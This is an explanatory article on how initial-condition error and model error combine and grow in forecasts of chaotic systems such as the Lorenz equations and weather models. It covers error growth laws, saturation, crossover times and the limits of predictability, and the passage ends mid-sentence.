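# Model error and initial-condition error in forecasts of chaotic systems, and how far learned corrections remove systematic error

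## What are the two errors in a forecast of a chaotic system?

A forecast from a mathematical model has two kinds of error. Initial-condition error is the difference between the state the forecast starts from and the true state at that moment, which the forecaster never knows exactly. Model error arises because the model's rules of change are not quite those of the real system, and it affects even a forecast that starts from the true state. If the system is chaotic, both errors grow as the forecast runs, and after a while nobody can tell from the size of the error which kind started it. Most of the evidence is about weather, because weather services compute forecasts every day and can check each one within days.

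Better observations reduce initial-condition error, and a better model reduces model error. If the same error recurs across forecasts, a correction based on statistics from past forecasts can also remove it, with fewer resources than either improvement would take. How much the correction can remove depends on how much of the error recurs.

In 1904 the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed what is now called numerical weather prediction, which means finding the present state of the atmosphere and then computing later states from physical laws (NASA Earth Observatory). Such a forecast can fail if either the state or the laws are not known accurately. *Model error in weather forecasting* (Orrell, Smith and colleagues, 2001) traces this division of forecast error to a book Bjerknes published in 1911.

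### State, trajectory and chaos

The state of a system is the full list of numbers that describes it at one moment. In a weather model, these numbers are the wind, temperature, pressure and moisture at points around the globe, and an operational forecasting model has about a hundred million of them (Vannitsem 2017, *Predictability of large-scale atmospheric motions*). A model is a rule that gives the rate of change of every number in the state from their present values. A computer applies the rule over a short time step to get a new state, then repeats this from the new state. The resulting sequence of states is a trajectory. Lead time is the time between the start of a forecast and the moment it describes, so a forecast started at noon on Monday has a lead time of three days when it describes noon on Thursday.

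In the 1950s the meteorologist Philip Thompson showed that errors in the starting state of a weather forecast grow until the forecast differs from the truth as much as two randomly chosen weather situations differ from each other. Edward Lorenz, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later found the same behaviour in a much smaller model. *Chaos at Fifty* (2013) describes how he was running a 12-variable model of the atmosphere on a Royal McBee LGP-30 computer and, to re-examine part of a run, typed in numbers from an earlier printout. The new run matched the old one at first, then diverged until the two had nothing in common, because the printout had rounded the computer's numbers (from 0.506127 to 0.506, in one case).

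Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, explained why this is not peculiar to one model. A system whose state stays within bounds must eventually come very close to a state it has already been in. If nearby trajectories stayed together, the system would then roughly repeat its own past. So in a system that never settles into repetition, nearby trajectories must move apart. Lorenz concluded that precise forecasts of the sufficiently distant future are impossible by any method unless the present state is known exactly. He did not know how distant that was for the real atmosphere, and allowed for anything from a few days to a few centuries. The paper does not use the word "chaos", as Science News' *Born half a century ago, chaos theory languished for years* points out. The word was later adopted for this sensitivity in systems whose rules contain no randomness.

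The usual measure of the sensitivity is the largest Lyapunov exponent. Start two trajectories a tiny distance $\delta_0$ apart and let $\delta(t)$ be their distance after time $t$. The exponent is

$$\lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty}\ \lim_{\delta_0\to 0}\ \frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{\delta(t)}{\delta_0},$$

which means that a very small error grows on average like $\delta_0 e^{\lambda t}$. A system with bounded motion and a positive $\lambda$ is chaotic. Setting $e^{\lambda t}=2$ gives the doubling time, $\ln 2/\lambda$, or about $0.69/\lambda$. The exponent is an average over a very long trajectory and for vanishingly small errors. Over a short stretch a real error may grow much faster than $\lambda$ suggests, or even shrink.

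### Both errors in one set of equations

Lorenz's 1963 paper also contains the three equations that researchers still use as a test bench. They are a drastic simplification of convection in a layer of fluid with a warm floor and a cool ceiling:

$$\frac{dX}{dt}=\sigma(Y-X),\qquad \frac{dY}{dt}=X(r-Z)-Y,\qquad \frac{dZ}{dt}=XY-bZ.$$

$X$ measures the strength of the overturning motion, and its sign gives the direction. $Y$ is proportional to the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and $Z$ is proportional to how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. $r$ sets the strength of the heating. With Lorenz's values, $\sigma=10$, $b=8/3$ and $r=28$, the state circles one of two points, $X=Y\approx 8.5$ or $X=Y\approx -8.5$, both with $Z=27$, and crosses from one to the other at irregular intervals. Each circuit takes about 0.7 time units.

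The first error is a small one in the starting state, and it grows even if the model is perfect. *Predictability*, by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, gives the exponent for $r=28$ as about 0.9, so the error doubles about every 0.77 time units, a little more than one circuit. A starting error of 0.001 doubles ten times in about 7.7 time units, growing about a thousandfold to a size of 1. Making the starting state ten times more accurate delays this by only $\ln 10/0.9$, or about 2.6 time units, and each further delay of that length requires another tenfold improvement in accuracy.

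A forecast can also go wrong when the starting state is exact but the model is not. If the real system has $r=28.0$ and the model has $r=28.1$, their second equations differ by $0.1X$. At $X=8.5$ the model's rate of change for $Y$ is too high by 0.85 per time unit, so after one step of 0.01 time units $Y$ is off by 0.0085. Better observations could not have prevented this error, which chaos then amplifies. Boffetta and colleagues found that a parameter error of this kind drives the growth of the forecast error only at first. Once the forecast error is about as large as the parameter error, it grows as a starting error of that size would.

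Shifting $r$ is a common way to isolate model error. *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* (2024) imitated a flawed weather model with $r=28.14$ and unperturbed starting states; without the shift, its forecasts would have matched the truth exactly. *Empirical correction of a toy climate model* (2011) tried values of $r$ from 25 to 31. In that paper, a model with $r=26$ left the true trajectory almost at once and kept circling its first point after the true system had crossed to the other.

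A wrong value of $r$ is still a mild fault, because choosing the right value would correct it. Weather models also leave out some processes, and they replace those too small for their grid, such as individual clouds, with approximate formulas called parameterisations. Vannitsem counts both as model error, along with numerical error, which occurs even when the equations are right. Boffetta and colleagues solved the Lorenz system twice from the same start, once with a coarse time step and once with a fine one, and the two solutions separated at the rate given by the exponent.

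In practice, both errors are present. Orrell and colleagues used the model with $r=28.1$ to run 500 forecasts from random points at a distance of 0.01 from the true state. The ball of states stretched into an ellipse around an unperturbed run of the same model, and some forecasts stayed within 0.01 of that run. But the whole ellipse moved to one side of the real system, which has $r=28.0$. By 0.08 time units, about a tenth of a doubling time, none of the 500 forecasts was within 0.01 of the true state.

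The two errors can also make each other worse. *Trajectory learning for ensemble forecasts via the continuous ranked probability score* (2025) tested several learned models on a larger Lorenz system, a ring of variables that imitates the weather around a circle of latitude. The first trial used perfect starting states, so all the error came from the models, and the second used perturbed ones. Most of the models behaved much as they had in the first trial, but in one, whose random term depended on the state, the error now grew faster than in the others for about the first 0.75 time units, because a wrong state gave the state-dependent part of the model a wrong input.

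Much of the theory makes the perfect-model assumption, which is that the model's rules are those of the real system, so all error starts in the initial state. Researchers often enforce this assumption by treating one run of a model as the truth and using other runs of the same model to forecast it. Such an experiment shows how fast initial-condition error grows, but it cannot show anything about model error because it has none. *Empirical correction of a toy climate model* uses the term "perfect model scenario" slightly more loosely, for models whose equations have the right form but the wrong value of $r$.

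### How forecasters find the starting state

In the Lorenz experiments, the researcher has the true state stored on a computer, but nobody has a complete record of the true state of the atmosphere. A weather service therefore estimates it in a cycle, usually repeated several times a day. The service combines observations from stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites with a short forecast from the previous cycle. This step is called data assimilation, and the resulting estimate of the current state is called the analysis. The service runs the next forecast from the analysis. It later verifies that forecast by comparing it with observations or, very often, with the analysis for the same time.

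Suppose the short forecast gives 12 °C at a place where a thermometer reads 10 °C. If we trust both equally, the analysis is 11 °C, and the analysis increment (the analysis minus the short forecast) is −1 °C. Where there is no thermometer, as may happen over the ocean, the analysis stays close to the model's 12 °C whatever the true temperature is. A later forecast that makes the same mistake will appear accurate there, because it is checked against an analysis that came largely from the model. The next forecast also starts from this analysis, so model error in one forecast becomes initial-condition error in the next.

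Researchers who need a long record of past states mostly use a reanalysis, such as ERA5 from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It applies one fixed assimilation system to decades of observations, which avoids the artificial jumps that come with each upgrade of an operational system. Like any analysis, it still relies on a model as well as observations.

Orrell and colleagues call the distinction between the two errors useful but "somewhat artificial". The real atmosphere has far more detail than any model state can hold, so "the true state" has to mean the truth translated into the model's variables, and there is more than one way to translate it. The definitions are still workable, but any measured split between the two errors depends on the analysis and on the variables the researchers chose.

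Because the starting state is uncertain, weather services also run ensembles, which are sets of forecasts for the same period that start from slightly different states and often use varied model physics. Forecasters use the ensemble's spread, the standard deviation of its members around their mean, to estimate how uncertain the forecast is.

### Bias, variance and errors that recur

The two causes say where an error comes from. Whether a correction can remove it is a separate matter, and for that forecasters split the error statistically. The mean squared error over many forecasts is the square of the average error, or bias, plus the variance of the errors around that average:

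$$\text{mean squared error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{error variance}.$$

If five night-time temperature forecasts miss by +3, +1, +2, +4 and 0 degrees, their average error, or bias, is +2 degrees. Their mean squared error is 6, the sum of the squared bias (4) and the variance (2). Subtracting 2 degrees from every forecast removes the bias and reduces the mean squared error to 2. The root-mean-square error (RMSE), its square root, falls by a smaller proportion, from 2.4 to 1.4 degrees.

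The remaining variance need not be random. Suppose the first and fourth nights were clear and the others cloudy. The model was then too warm by an average of 3.5 degrees on clear nights and 1 degree on cloudy ones. Subtracting the average error for each kind of night reduces the mean squared error to 0.5. Five nights are far too few to trust those averages, though, and part of the gain would vanish on new nights. Systematic error is any error that recurs, whether across all cases or only across cases with similar states.

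A constant error is the easiest to correct, because one subtraction removes it. A seasonal error needs a different subtraction for each time of year. Orrell and colleagues found signs of a small seasonal or constant error in the one-day errors of ECMWF forecasts from a hundred days beginning in October 1999. If errors on different days had no common part, the cosine of the angle between them would average zero. It averaged 0.038 for randomly chosen pairs of days, which they took as evidence of an error that is at least seasonal. If the errors were similar in size from day to day, this average implies that the squared bias was only about 4 per cent of the mean squared error. A hundred days is too short a period to distinguish a seasonal error from a permanent one.

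State-dependent error is model error that varies with the state of the system. In the Lorenz example, all the model error is of this kind. The model with $r=28.1$ gets the rate of change of $Y$ wrong by $0.1X$. The equations stay the same if $X$ and $Y$ both change sign, so $X$ averages zero over a long run. Averaging the error in that rate over a long record would therefore show no bias, but a correction that used the current value of $X$ could remove the error entirely.

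A recurring forecast error can also come from biased observations. Suppose the model is perfect but the aircraft thermometers all read one degree too high, making every analysis too warm. Each forecast starts too warm and drifts back towards the correct climate, so it looks too cold against the next analysis, which the same thermometers have warmed. The forecaster sees a steady cold bias and is likely to blame the model. A correction fitted to those errors would add the thermometers' warm bias to a perfect model's forecasts, and verification against the same analyses would score it as an improvement.

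## How do the two errors combine while they are still small?

While a forecast error is small, one linear equation describes the effect of both its sources. Write the true system as $d\mathbf x/dt=F(\mathbf x)$ and the model as $d\mathbf x/dt=G(\mathbf x)$, and let $\mathbf e$ be the forecast state minus the true state. The error changes at the rate $G(\mathbf x+\mathbf e)-F(\mathbf x)$. If $\mathbf e$ is small, $G(\mathbf x+\mathbf e)$ is close to $G(\mathbf x)+J\mathbf e$, which gives

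$$\frac{d\mathbf e}{dt}=J\mathbf e+\mathbf g,\qquad \mathbf g=G(\mathbf x)-F(\mathbf x).$$

$J$ is the model's Jacobian, a matrix whose entries measure how each variable's rate of change responds to a small change in each variable. These entries vary along the trajectory. The vector $\mathbf g$ is the tendency error, which is the error in the model's rate of change at the true state. For the Lorenz model with $r=28.1$ instead of 28.0, the only non-zero component of $\mathbf g$ is $0.1X$, in the equation for $Y$.

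The solution is

$$\mathbf e(t)=M(t,0)\,\mathbf e(0)+\int_0^t M(t,\tau)\,\mathbf g(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

The propagator matrix $M(t,\tau)$ turns a small error at time $\tau$ into the resulting error at time $t$. The first term is therefore the initial-condition error after it has grown for the whole forecast. The second term sums the small errors that the model adds at every moment, each after it has grown for the time that remains. Once $\mathbf e$ is large enough, $J\mathbf e$ outweighs $\mathbf g$, and the error grows as if it had all been there from the start, which is what Boffetta and colleagues saw in the Lorenz system. Without the propagator, the integral is the tendency error summed along the true trajectory, which Orrell and colleagues call the drift and use to measure model error.

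Call the two terms $\mathbf e_i$ and $\mathbf e_m$. The mean squared error over many forecasts is then

$$\langle|\mathbf e|^2\rangle=\langle|\mathbf e_i|^2\rangle+\langle|\mathbf e_m|^2\rangle+2\langle\mathbf e_i\cdot\mathbf e_m\rangle.$$

The last term is zero if the two errors are unrelated and at least one of them averages zero.

### How fast each error grows at first

In a chaotic system, the contribution of initial-condition error to the mean squared error grows roughly like $e^{2\lambda t}$ once the error has aligned with the fastest-growing directions. Model error starts from zero. For a short while, the injected errors add up with little amplification, so their total depends on how long $\mathbf g$ keeps its sign.

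Suppose a model warms the air by 0.1 °C per hour too much. The error is 1.2 °C after 12 hours and 2.4 °C after 24, and the squared error goes from 1.44 to 5.76. Now suppose the model is wrong by 0.1 °C every hour, but with a sign that is random from one hour to the next. Most of the hourly errors cancel, and the mean squared error is only 0.12 after 12 hours and 0.24 after 24. Doubling the lead time quadruples the squared error in the first case and doubles it in the second:

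$$\text{persistent error: }\langle|\mathbf g|^2\rangle\,t^2,\qquad\text{rapidly fluctuating error: }q\,t,$$

where $q$ is the strength of the fluctuations.

The $t^2$ law requires the model error to persist within a forecast, but not to recur in every forecast. In the Lorenz example, $0.1X$ averages zero over a long run, but $X$ keeps its sign while the state circles one of the two points, so the error accumulates during a short forecast. A constant correction could remove the part of the error that appears in the average. Carrassi, Vannitsem and Nicolis (2008), in *Model error and sequential data assimilation. A deterministic formulation*, note that if the starting states are unbiased, the average error initially grows as $\langle\mathbf g\rangle t$. With a perfect model, it would stay at zero for as long as the linear equation holds.

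Meteorologists long treated growth of the squared error in proportion to $t$ as normal. In 1978, Cecil Leith proposed the equation $dE/dt=\lambda E+S$, with a constant error source $S$. Vannitsem (2005) points out in *Model error dynamics and regional modeling* that Leith did not distinguish between the squared error and its root. If $E$ is the root-mean-square error, a constant source makes the squared error grow as $t^2$, but if $E$ is the squared error, it grows as $t$, as it would for noise.

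Vannitsem and Toth (2002), in *Short-Term Dynamics of Model Errors*, argued that the linear view needed revision. They analysed a simplified error equation with two kinds of random source, one with no memory (white noise) and one whose values persist for a while. The squared error grew either linearly or quadratically with time, and they found that quadratic growth was the generic case. When they truncated the small scales in two spatially extended systems, the squared error in the larger scales again followed $t^2$ closely for short times. Catherine Nicolis generalised this quadratic law in two papers, published in 2003 and 2004. It holds for wrong parameters and for missing variables, as long as the error has some memory.

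This makes white noise a poor substitute for model error, although adding noise to a model's equations is a common remedy. *A unified approach to the dynamics of model errors* (Nicolis, 2006) explains that the error sources generally depend on the model's own variables in complicated ways. *Dynamics of model error* (Nicolis, 2004) compared a model with and without added noise. The noise made the predictions of mean values worse, though it could bring the model's variability closer to that of the reference system.

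According to Vannitsem's 2005 lecture, the $t^2$ law holds only for times shorter than the inverse of the magnitude of the most negative Lyapunov exponent. A system has one Lyapunov exponent per variable, and the negative ones give the rates at which errors shrink in some directions. For the 1963 Lorenz system, the most negative exponent is about −14.6, so the law holds for less than 0.07 time units, about a tenth of the time the system takes to complete one circuit.

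A realistic model may leave the small-error regime even sooner. Vannitsem ran 140 pairs of forecasts from the summer of 2004 with a regional weather model centred on France. The two forecasts in each pair started from the same state but used different formulas for convection. Over 12 hours the mean squared difference in wind grew more slowly than $t^2$, and he stressed that the difference was not small, although the theory requires it to be.

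The equation also shows that whether an error counts as model error depends on which variables one includes in the system. Vannitsem and Duan (2024), in *A Note on the Role of the Initial Error Structure*, coupled a three-variable model of the tropical Pacific to a 36-variable model of the middle latitudes, with the tropics affecting the middle latitudes but not the reverse. Errors in the tropical model take about nine years to grow by a factor of $e$, whereas those in the middle latitudes grow within days. An error in the tropical starting state therefore hardly changes during a weather forecast, and it enters the middle-latitude equations as a nearly constant $\mathbf g$. If the middle-latitude starting state is almost exact, the squared error there grows as $t^2$ at first, as it would if a parameter were wrong.

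### When model error overtakes initial-condition error

A single variable is enough to show how the two contributions compare. Let the error grow at a constant rate $\lambda$, let the starting error have mean zero and standard deviation $s$, and let the model add error at a constant rate $m$. The solution above then becomes

$$\text{MSE}(t)=s^2e^{2\lambda t}+\left(\frac{m}{\lambda}\right)^2\left(e^{\lambda t}-1\right)^2.$$

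The first part comes from initial-condition error and the second from model error. They are equal at the crossover time

$$t_c=-\frac1\lambda\ln\left(1-\frac{\lambda s}{m}\right),$$

which exists only if $m>\lambda s$. Since $\lambda s$ is the rate at which the starting error itself begins to grow, model error catches up only if the model adds error faster than that.

Take $\lambda=0.35$ per day, so that errors double in about two days, and $s=1$. The contributions to the mean squared error are:

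| Lead time (days) | Initial-condition error | Model error, $m=0.7$ per day | Model error, $m=0.3$ per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 16.4 | 37.3 | 6.9 |

The two contributions become equal at about 2 days with $m=0.7$, but never with $m=0.3$, because 0.3 is less than 0.35. In both cases their ratio approaches a constant, since both eventually grow as $e^{2\lambda t}$. Model error's share of the mean squared error approaches 80 per cent for $m=0.7$ and 42 per cent for $m=0.3$. These limits come from the linear equation, and in a real forecast error growth slows and saturates before the shares get very close to them.

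Better observations make the crossover happen earlier. If the starting error is half as large, the model with $m=0.7$ reaches the crossover after 0.8 days instead of 2. The model with $m=0.3$, which never reached it with the larger starting error, now does so after 2.5 days. An unchanged model can therefore become the main source of error when the analyses improve.

So far the two errors have been independent. If the starting error and the model's error rate have a correlation $\rho$, the mean squared error gains the cross term

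$$2\rho\, s\,e^{\lambda t}\,\frac m\lambda\left(e^{\lambda t}-1\right).$$

For $m=0.7$, each contribution is 4 at the crossover and the cross term is $8\rho$. A correlation of 0.5 raises the total from 8 to 12, and −0.5 lowers it to 4. The cross term is initially proportional to $t$, while model error's own contribution is initially proportional to $t^2$. With $\rho=0.5$, the cross term is larger than model error's own contribution until the crossover.

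Such a correlation is likely in practice, because an analysis inherits model error from the previous short forecast, and that error often has the same sign as the model error in the next few hours. The starting error can also offset the model error. A forecast can then be more accurate with both errors than with either alone, so correcting only one would make it worse.

### Why the total error can fall at first

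A forecast in a chaotic system does not have to lose accuracy from the first moment. Suppose the starting errors are isotropic, which means that every variable has an independent error of mean zero and the same variance $\varepsilon^2$. At the start, the mean squared error then changes at the rate

$$\left.\frac{d}{dt}\langle|\mathbf e|^2\rangle\right|_{t=0}=2\varepsilon^2\,\operatorname{tr}J,$$

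where $\operatorname{tr}J$ is the trace, the sum of the Jacobian's diagonal entries. Model error does not appear because its contribution begins with $t^2$. The trace is also the rate at which a small volume of states expands or contracts. In a dissipative system, one with friction or other damping, such volumes shrink on average, so the average trace is negative and the error falls at first.

Two directions are enough to see the effect. Let errors grow at 0.35 per day in one and shrink at 1 per day in the other, with a starting variance of 1 in each. The trace is −0.65 per day, and the mean squared error is

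$$e^{0.7t}+e^{-2t}.$$

The error starts at 2, falls to 1.77 after about 9 hours, and returns to 2 after about 20 hours. At first the damped half of the error shrinks faster than the other half grows, but it shrinks more slowly as less of it remains. If the model also adds error at 0.7 per day in the growing direction, the total falls only to 1.83, after 6.6 hours.

Nicolis, Perdigão and Vannitsem (2009), in *Dynamics of Prediction Errors under the Combined Effect of Initial Condition and Model Errors*, derived general conditions for a minimum and a crossover to exist. They assumed small, uncorrelated starting errors and small errors in the model's parameters. Perdigão's doctoral thesis (2010), *Nonlinear Statistics and Dynamics of Atmospheric Predictability and Downscaling*, also contains the derivation, which expands the mean squared error in powers of $t$ up to $t^3$ and averages over starting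 errors and over the states the system visits. With isotropic starting errors, the mean squared error in a dissipative system that also has unstable directions must pass through a minimum, even if the model is perfect. Model error makes the minimum occur earlier. A crossover need not occur. Near a saddle point, the two-direction example above, it requires $m>\lambda s$, just as with a single variable.

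They tested the expansion on three kinds of low-order model. The simplest was the bistable equation $dx/dt=\mu x-x^3$, which has two stable resting states for positive $\mu$. Near either state, starting errors only shrink, so the squared error has no minimum if the model is perfect. If $\mu$ is slightly wrong, the forecast settles at a slightly wrong resting state, and the squared error passes through a minimum before rising to a level set by this displacement. The expansion fitted well for $\mu=0.1$. For $\mu=1$, where damping is much stronger, it missed the minimum, and they had to replace the polynomial with a ratio of polynomials to follow the exact curve for longer. The second test was a saddle point, where the fit again depended on the damping and was better when the damping was closer in strength to the growth.

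The third was the 1963 Lorenz system, with a starting error of 0.001 and errors in $r$ as large as 0.005. The trace is −13.7 at every state, so the error falls steeply at first. Perdigão reports that theory and simulation were practically indistinguishable until well after the minimum. The crossover came after the minimum, and it came very soon when model error was large. When the two errors were similar in size, it came so late that three powers of $t$ no longer described the growth of the starting error well.

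One of the Lorenz experiments shows the effect of the cross term. Every starting value of $Z$ had an extra, constant error. When $r$ was also too high, the minimum became deeper and came later. The equation for $Y$ contains $X(r-Z)$, so while the extra error in $Z$ lasts, a $Z$ that is too high offsets an $r$ that is too high.

How far this applies to weather forecasts depends mainly on their starting errors, which are not isotropic. Repeated cycles of short forecasts and observations leave errors that lie largely in the growing directions. To imitate this, Perdigão used a simplified three-level model of the global atmosphere with 1,518 variables. Random starting errors gave the expected minimum. He then let the errors develop in the model for 24 or 72 hours before the forecast, rescaling them every 12 hours to keep them small. The longer they had developed, the earlier and shallower the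 minimum became, until it vanished. The fall in error also depends on how one measures error, because giving some variables more weight than others replaces the trace with a weighted sum that may not be negative.

### A test with 36 variables

Carrassi and colleagues tested the short-time laws on Lorenz's ring of weather variables, which he introduced in 1996, here with 36 of them:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=\alpha(x_{i+1}-x_{i-2})\,x_{i-1}-\beta x_i+F.$$

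The product term mimics transport by the wind, $-\beta x_i$ is damping, and $F$ is a constant forcing. At the true values $\alpha=\beta=1$ and $F=8$, with one time unit equal to five days, the largest exponent is 0.33 per day and the most negative is −0.97 per day. Small errors therefore double in about two days, and the $t^2$ law should hold for up to a day.

The researchers tested eight models. Six had one parameter wrong by 20 per cent, and two had all three parameters wrong by that amount. They ran forecasts from 100,000 states with random starting errors of about a tenth of the system's natural variability. For the two models with every parameter wrong, the mean evolved starting error plus the approximation $\langle\mathbf g\rangle t$ matched the average error to within about 10 per cent up to 12 hours, and less well at 24. For the mean squared error, adding the $t^2$ term to the growth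 of the starting error improved the fit in six of the eight models. In the other two, only the damping was wrong, and model error had hardly any effect within a day.

Leaving out the cross term reduced accuracy only slightly, as one would expect when the starting errors are random. This result is weak evidence about forecasts that start from an analysis made with the same wrong model.

They also used the $t^2$ law in data assimilation, with an extended Kalman filter, which estimates the size of the short forecast's error and weights the forecast and observations accordingly. A filter that ignores model error gives the forecast too much weight. In the worst of the eight models, with observations every six hours, the squared error of the analysis was 11.9 per cent of the system's natural variance when the filter ignored model error. Treating model error as white noise, with a variance proportional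 to the time between observations, reduced this to 3.2 per cent, and the $t^2$ law reduced it to 2.5 per cent.

Tuning the size of the white noise for six-hourly observations could have produced the same gain, from 3.2 to 2.5, because the two versions added the same matrix to the estimated forecast error, apart from a factor equal to the time between observations. The $t^2$ version needed no such tuning. When the researchers multiplied its matrix by various factors, a factor of 1 worked best whether the observations came every 3, 6 or 12 hours. But they had calculated the mean and variance of the tendency error from the true equations, which nobody has for the atmosphere.

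## How does error growth change from small errors to saturation?

The linear equation describes a forecast error only while the error is small. As the error grows, the terms that the equation omits, which contain squares and higher powers of the error, become important and on average slow the growth. Eventually the error stops growing, because the forecast and the true state both stay within a limited range of possible weather. These three stages are called the linear, nonlinear and saturated regimes.

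To find out which regime a forecast is in, a researcher can run the model from one state, again with a small change to that state, and again with the change doubled. Doubling the change doubles the later difference from the first run in the linear regime, increases it by less than a factor of two in the nonlinear regime, and leaves its average over many cases the same in the saturated regime. Plotting the logarithm of the error against lead time is a quicker but rougher test. The curve is straight where the error grows exponentially, bends as growth slows, and flattens at saturation.

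### The level at which error saturates

Let $x$ be the true value of some variable at a very long lead time, and $y$ the forecast value. By then the forecast has lost all memory of its starting state, so $x$ and $y$ are independent. The true value has a long-term mean $\mu$ and a variance $C$, the climatological variance, which measures how much the variable departs from its average for the time of year. The forecast value has the model's own mean $\mu_m$ and variance $C_m$. The mean squared error is then

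$$\langle(y-x)^2\rangle=C+C_m+(\mu_m-\mu)^2.$$

If the model's weather varies as much as real weather, $C_m=C$ and the mean squared error saturates at $2C$ plus the squared bias. Forecasting the climatological mean $\mu$ every day gives a mean squared error of only $C$, because that forecast does not vary.

Suppose temperature at some place has a standard deviation of 5 °C, so $C=25$. An unbiased model's mean squared error saturates at 50, or an RMSE of 7.1 °C, while the climatological mean has an RMSE of 5 °C. If the model's climate is 2 °C too warm, its mean squared error saturates at 54, or an RMSE of 7.3 °C. A single forecast therefore becomes worse than the climatological mean well before its error saturates, and with an unbiased model this happens when the mean squared error passes half its saturation level.

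The mean of $m$ independent forecasts has a variance of $C/m$, so its error saturates at $(1+1/m)C$ rather than the $2C$ of a single forecast, as Crisan and Ghil (2022) note in *Asymptotic behavior of the forecast-assimilation process with unstable dynamics*. A model with too little variability also saturates at a lower error, even though its forecasts are no better. Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, pointed out that giving a forecast the correct variance can increase its mean squared error, which he considered a serious shortcoming of the measure.

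### Three growth laws

Meteorologists have mostly used three simple equations to describe the average error between the start of a forecast and saturation. The first is Leith's equation, $dV/dt=\alpha V+S$, where $V$ is the mean squared error. Its solution is

$$V(t)=V_0\,e^{\alpha t}+\frac S\alpha\left(e^{\alpha t}-1\right).$$

Once the exponential is large, the source $S$ has the same effect as adding $S/\alpha$ to the starting error $V_0$. The equation has no term that limits growth, so it can apply only to the early part of a forecast.

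The 1982 paper by Lorenz uses an equation for the root-mean-square error $R$ that does saturate but has no source:

$$\frac{dR}{dt}=\gamma R-bR^2.$$

Small errors grow at the rate $\gamma$, and growth stops at $R=\gamma/b$. Lorenz fitted this growth law to the differences between ECMWF forecasts that started on different days but predicted the weather for the same day. Since both forecasts came from the same model, their difference contained no model error. For Z500, the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface and the usual test variable for large-scale weather, he obtained a doubling time of 2.4 days for small errors and a limit of 110 m. Larger errors took longer to double, so even the smallest difference in his data, 25 m, took about 3.5 days.

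Under the law with these values, doubling the starting error eventually has almost no effect. Starting errors of 1 m and 2 m grow to about 4 m and 8 m after 5 days, 45 m and 64 m after 15 days, and 108 m and 109 m after 30 days.

In 1987, Amnon Dalcher and Eugenia Kalnay combined a source with saturation. If $v$ is the error variance as a share of its saturation level, their law is

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=(av+s)(1-v).$$

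Here $a$ is the growth rate of small squared errors and $s$ is a constant source, which Kalnay and Dalcher (1985) attributed to model error. While $v$ is small, this is Leith's equation. The factor $1-v$ then slows the growth and finally stops it. The ratio $(av+s)/(1-v)$ grows exponentially at the rate $a+s$, which gives the solution

$$v(t)=\frac{KE-s}{KE+a},\qquad E=e^{(a+s)t},\qquad K=\frac{av_0+s}{1-v_0}.$$

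The table uses $a=0.7$ per day, so small root-mean-square errors double in about two days, and $v_0=0.01$, so the initial RMSE is one tenth of its saturation level. It gives the time for the error variance to reach half its saturation level, when an unbiased single forecast becomes no better than the climatological mean.

| Starting error variance $v_0$ | Days to half of saturation, $s=0$ | Days to half of saturation, $s=0.01$ per day |
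|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.005 | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.0001 | 13.2 | 6.0 |
| 0 | never | 6.0 |

Halving the starting variance gains 1.0 day without the source but only 0.3 days with it, because at first the source adds 0.01 per day to the variance while growth of the starting error adds only $av_0=0.007$. With the source, even an exact starting state gains less than a day.

The law is less reliable for the first hours because, with an exact starting state, it gives linear growth, $v\approx st$, whereas a persistent model error makes $v$ grow as $t^2$.

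All three equations describe average error, but individual forecasts with the same starting error can saturate days apart. In *Forecast error growth*, Bach, Crisan and Ghil (2025) therefore extended Dalcher and Kalnay's law with a random term proportional to the error. They fitted this model to pairs of ECMWF ensemble members from January 2007 and obtained $a\approx0.61$ and $s\approx0.013$ per day, close to the values in the example. The model reproduced both the mean and the scatter of individual error curves, though it underestimated the error at day 3. In the model, the times at which forecasts pass a given error threshold have a long tail towards late times, so a few forecasts stay useful much longer than most.

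When Bach and colleagues compared the forecasts with ERA5 instead of with each other, the fitted saturation level was considerably higher. They attributed the increase to systematic error, which fits the formula for saturation because it includes the squared bias.

### Why better starting states bring diminishing returns

Without a source, each of these laws gives small errors a fixed growth rate, so each halving of a small starting error extends the useful forecast by the same amount of time. Lorenz argued in 1969 that in the atmosphere the growth rate instead depends on the size of the feature containing the error. Errors in large weather systems double in days, those in thunderstorms in hours or less, and those in smaller eddies faster still. An error in a small feature soon saturates, but by then it has disturbed slightly larger features, where the error grows and saturates in turn. This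 continues up to the largest weather systems. Lorenz later wrote that even if observations captured the larger scales perfectly, uncertainty in the smaller scales would within about a day produce errors in the larger ones that match those from current observations.

Whether this sets a limit depends on the energy spectrum, which is the distribution of kinetic energy over motions of different sizes. The wavenumber $k$ counts waves per unit distance, so a large $k$ means small features. If the energy falls off as $k^{-5/3}$, the time an error takes to spread to features twice as large is multiplied by $2^{-2/3}$, or about 0.63, each time the scale is halved. Suppose the last step, to the largest weather systems, takes 4 days. The steps before it then take 2.5, 1.6, 1.0 and 0.6 days, and so on. However many steps there are, they take at most 10.8 days in total. Observations good enough to confine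 the initial errors to scales below the five largest steps would give 9.7 days, and perfect knowledge of everything smaller would add only 1.1 days.

If the energy falls off as $k^{-3}$, every step takes equally long, and there is no limit. The atmosphere's spectrum is close to $k^{-3}$ for large weather systems and close to $k^{-5/3}$ for features smaller than a few hundred kilometres, so the theory gives no simple answer. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's calculation was that he used an equation for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results for a $k^{-5/3}$ spectrum. Judt (2018), in *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations*, reports that turbulence models of varying sophistication have since confirmed that the limit depends on the spectrum's slope.

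Errors also lack a single growth rate in much simpler systems. *Predictability in Systems with Many Characteristic Times* describes coupled chaotic maps, some fast and some slow. The error in the slowest map grew roughly as a power of time, because errors in the faster maps saturated one after another. The largest Lyapunov exponent belongs to the fastest map, so it mattered little for long forecasts of the slow one.

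Brisch and Kantz (2019), in *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems*, turned this into a growth law. They let the growth rate depend on the size of the error:

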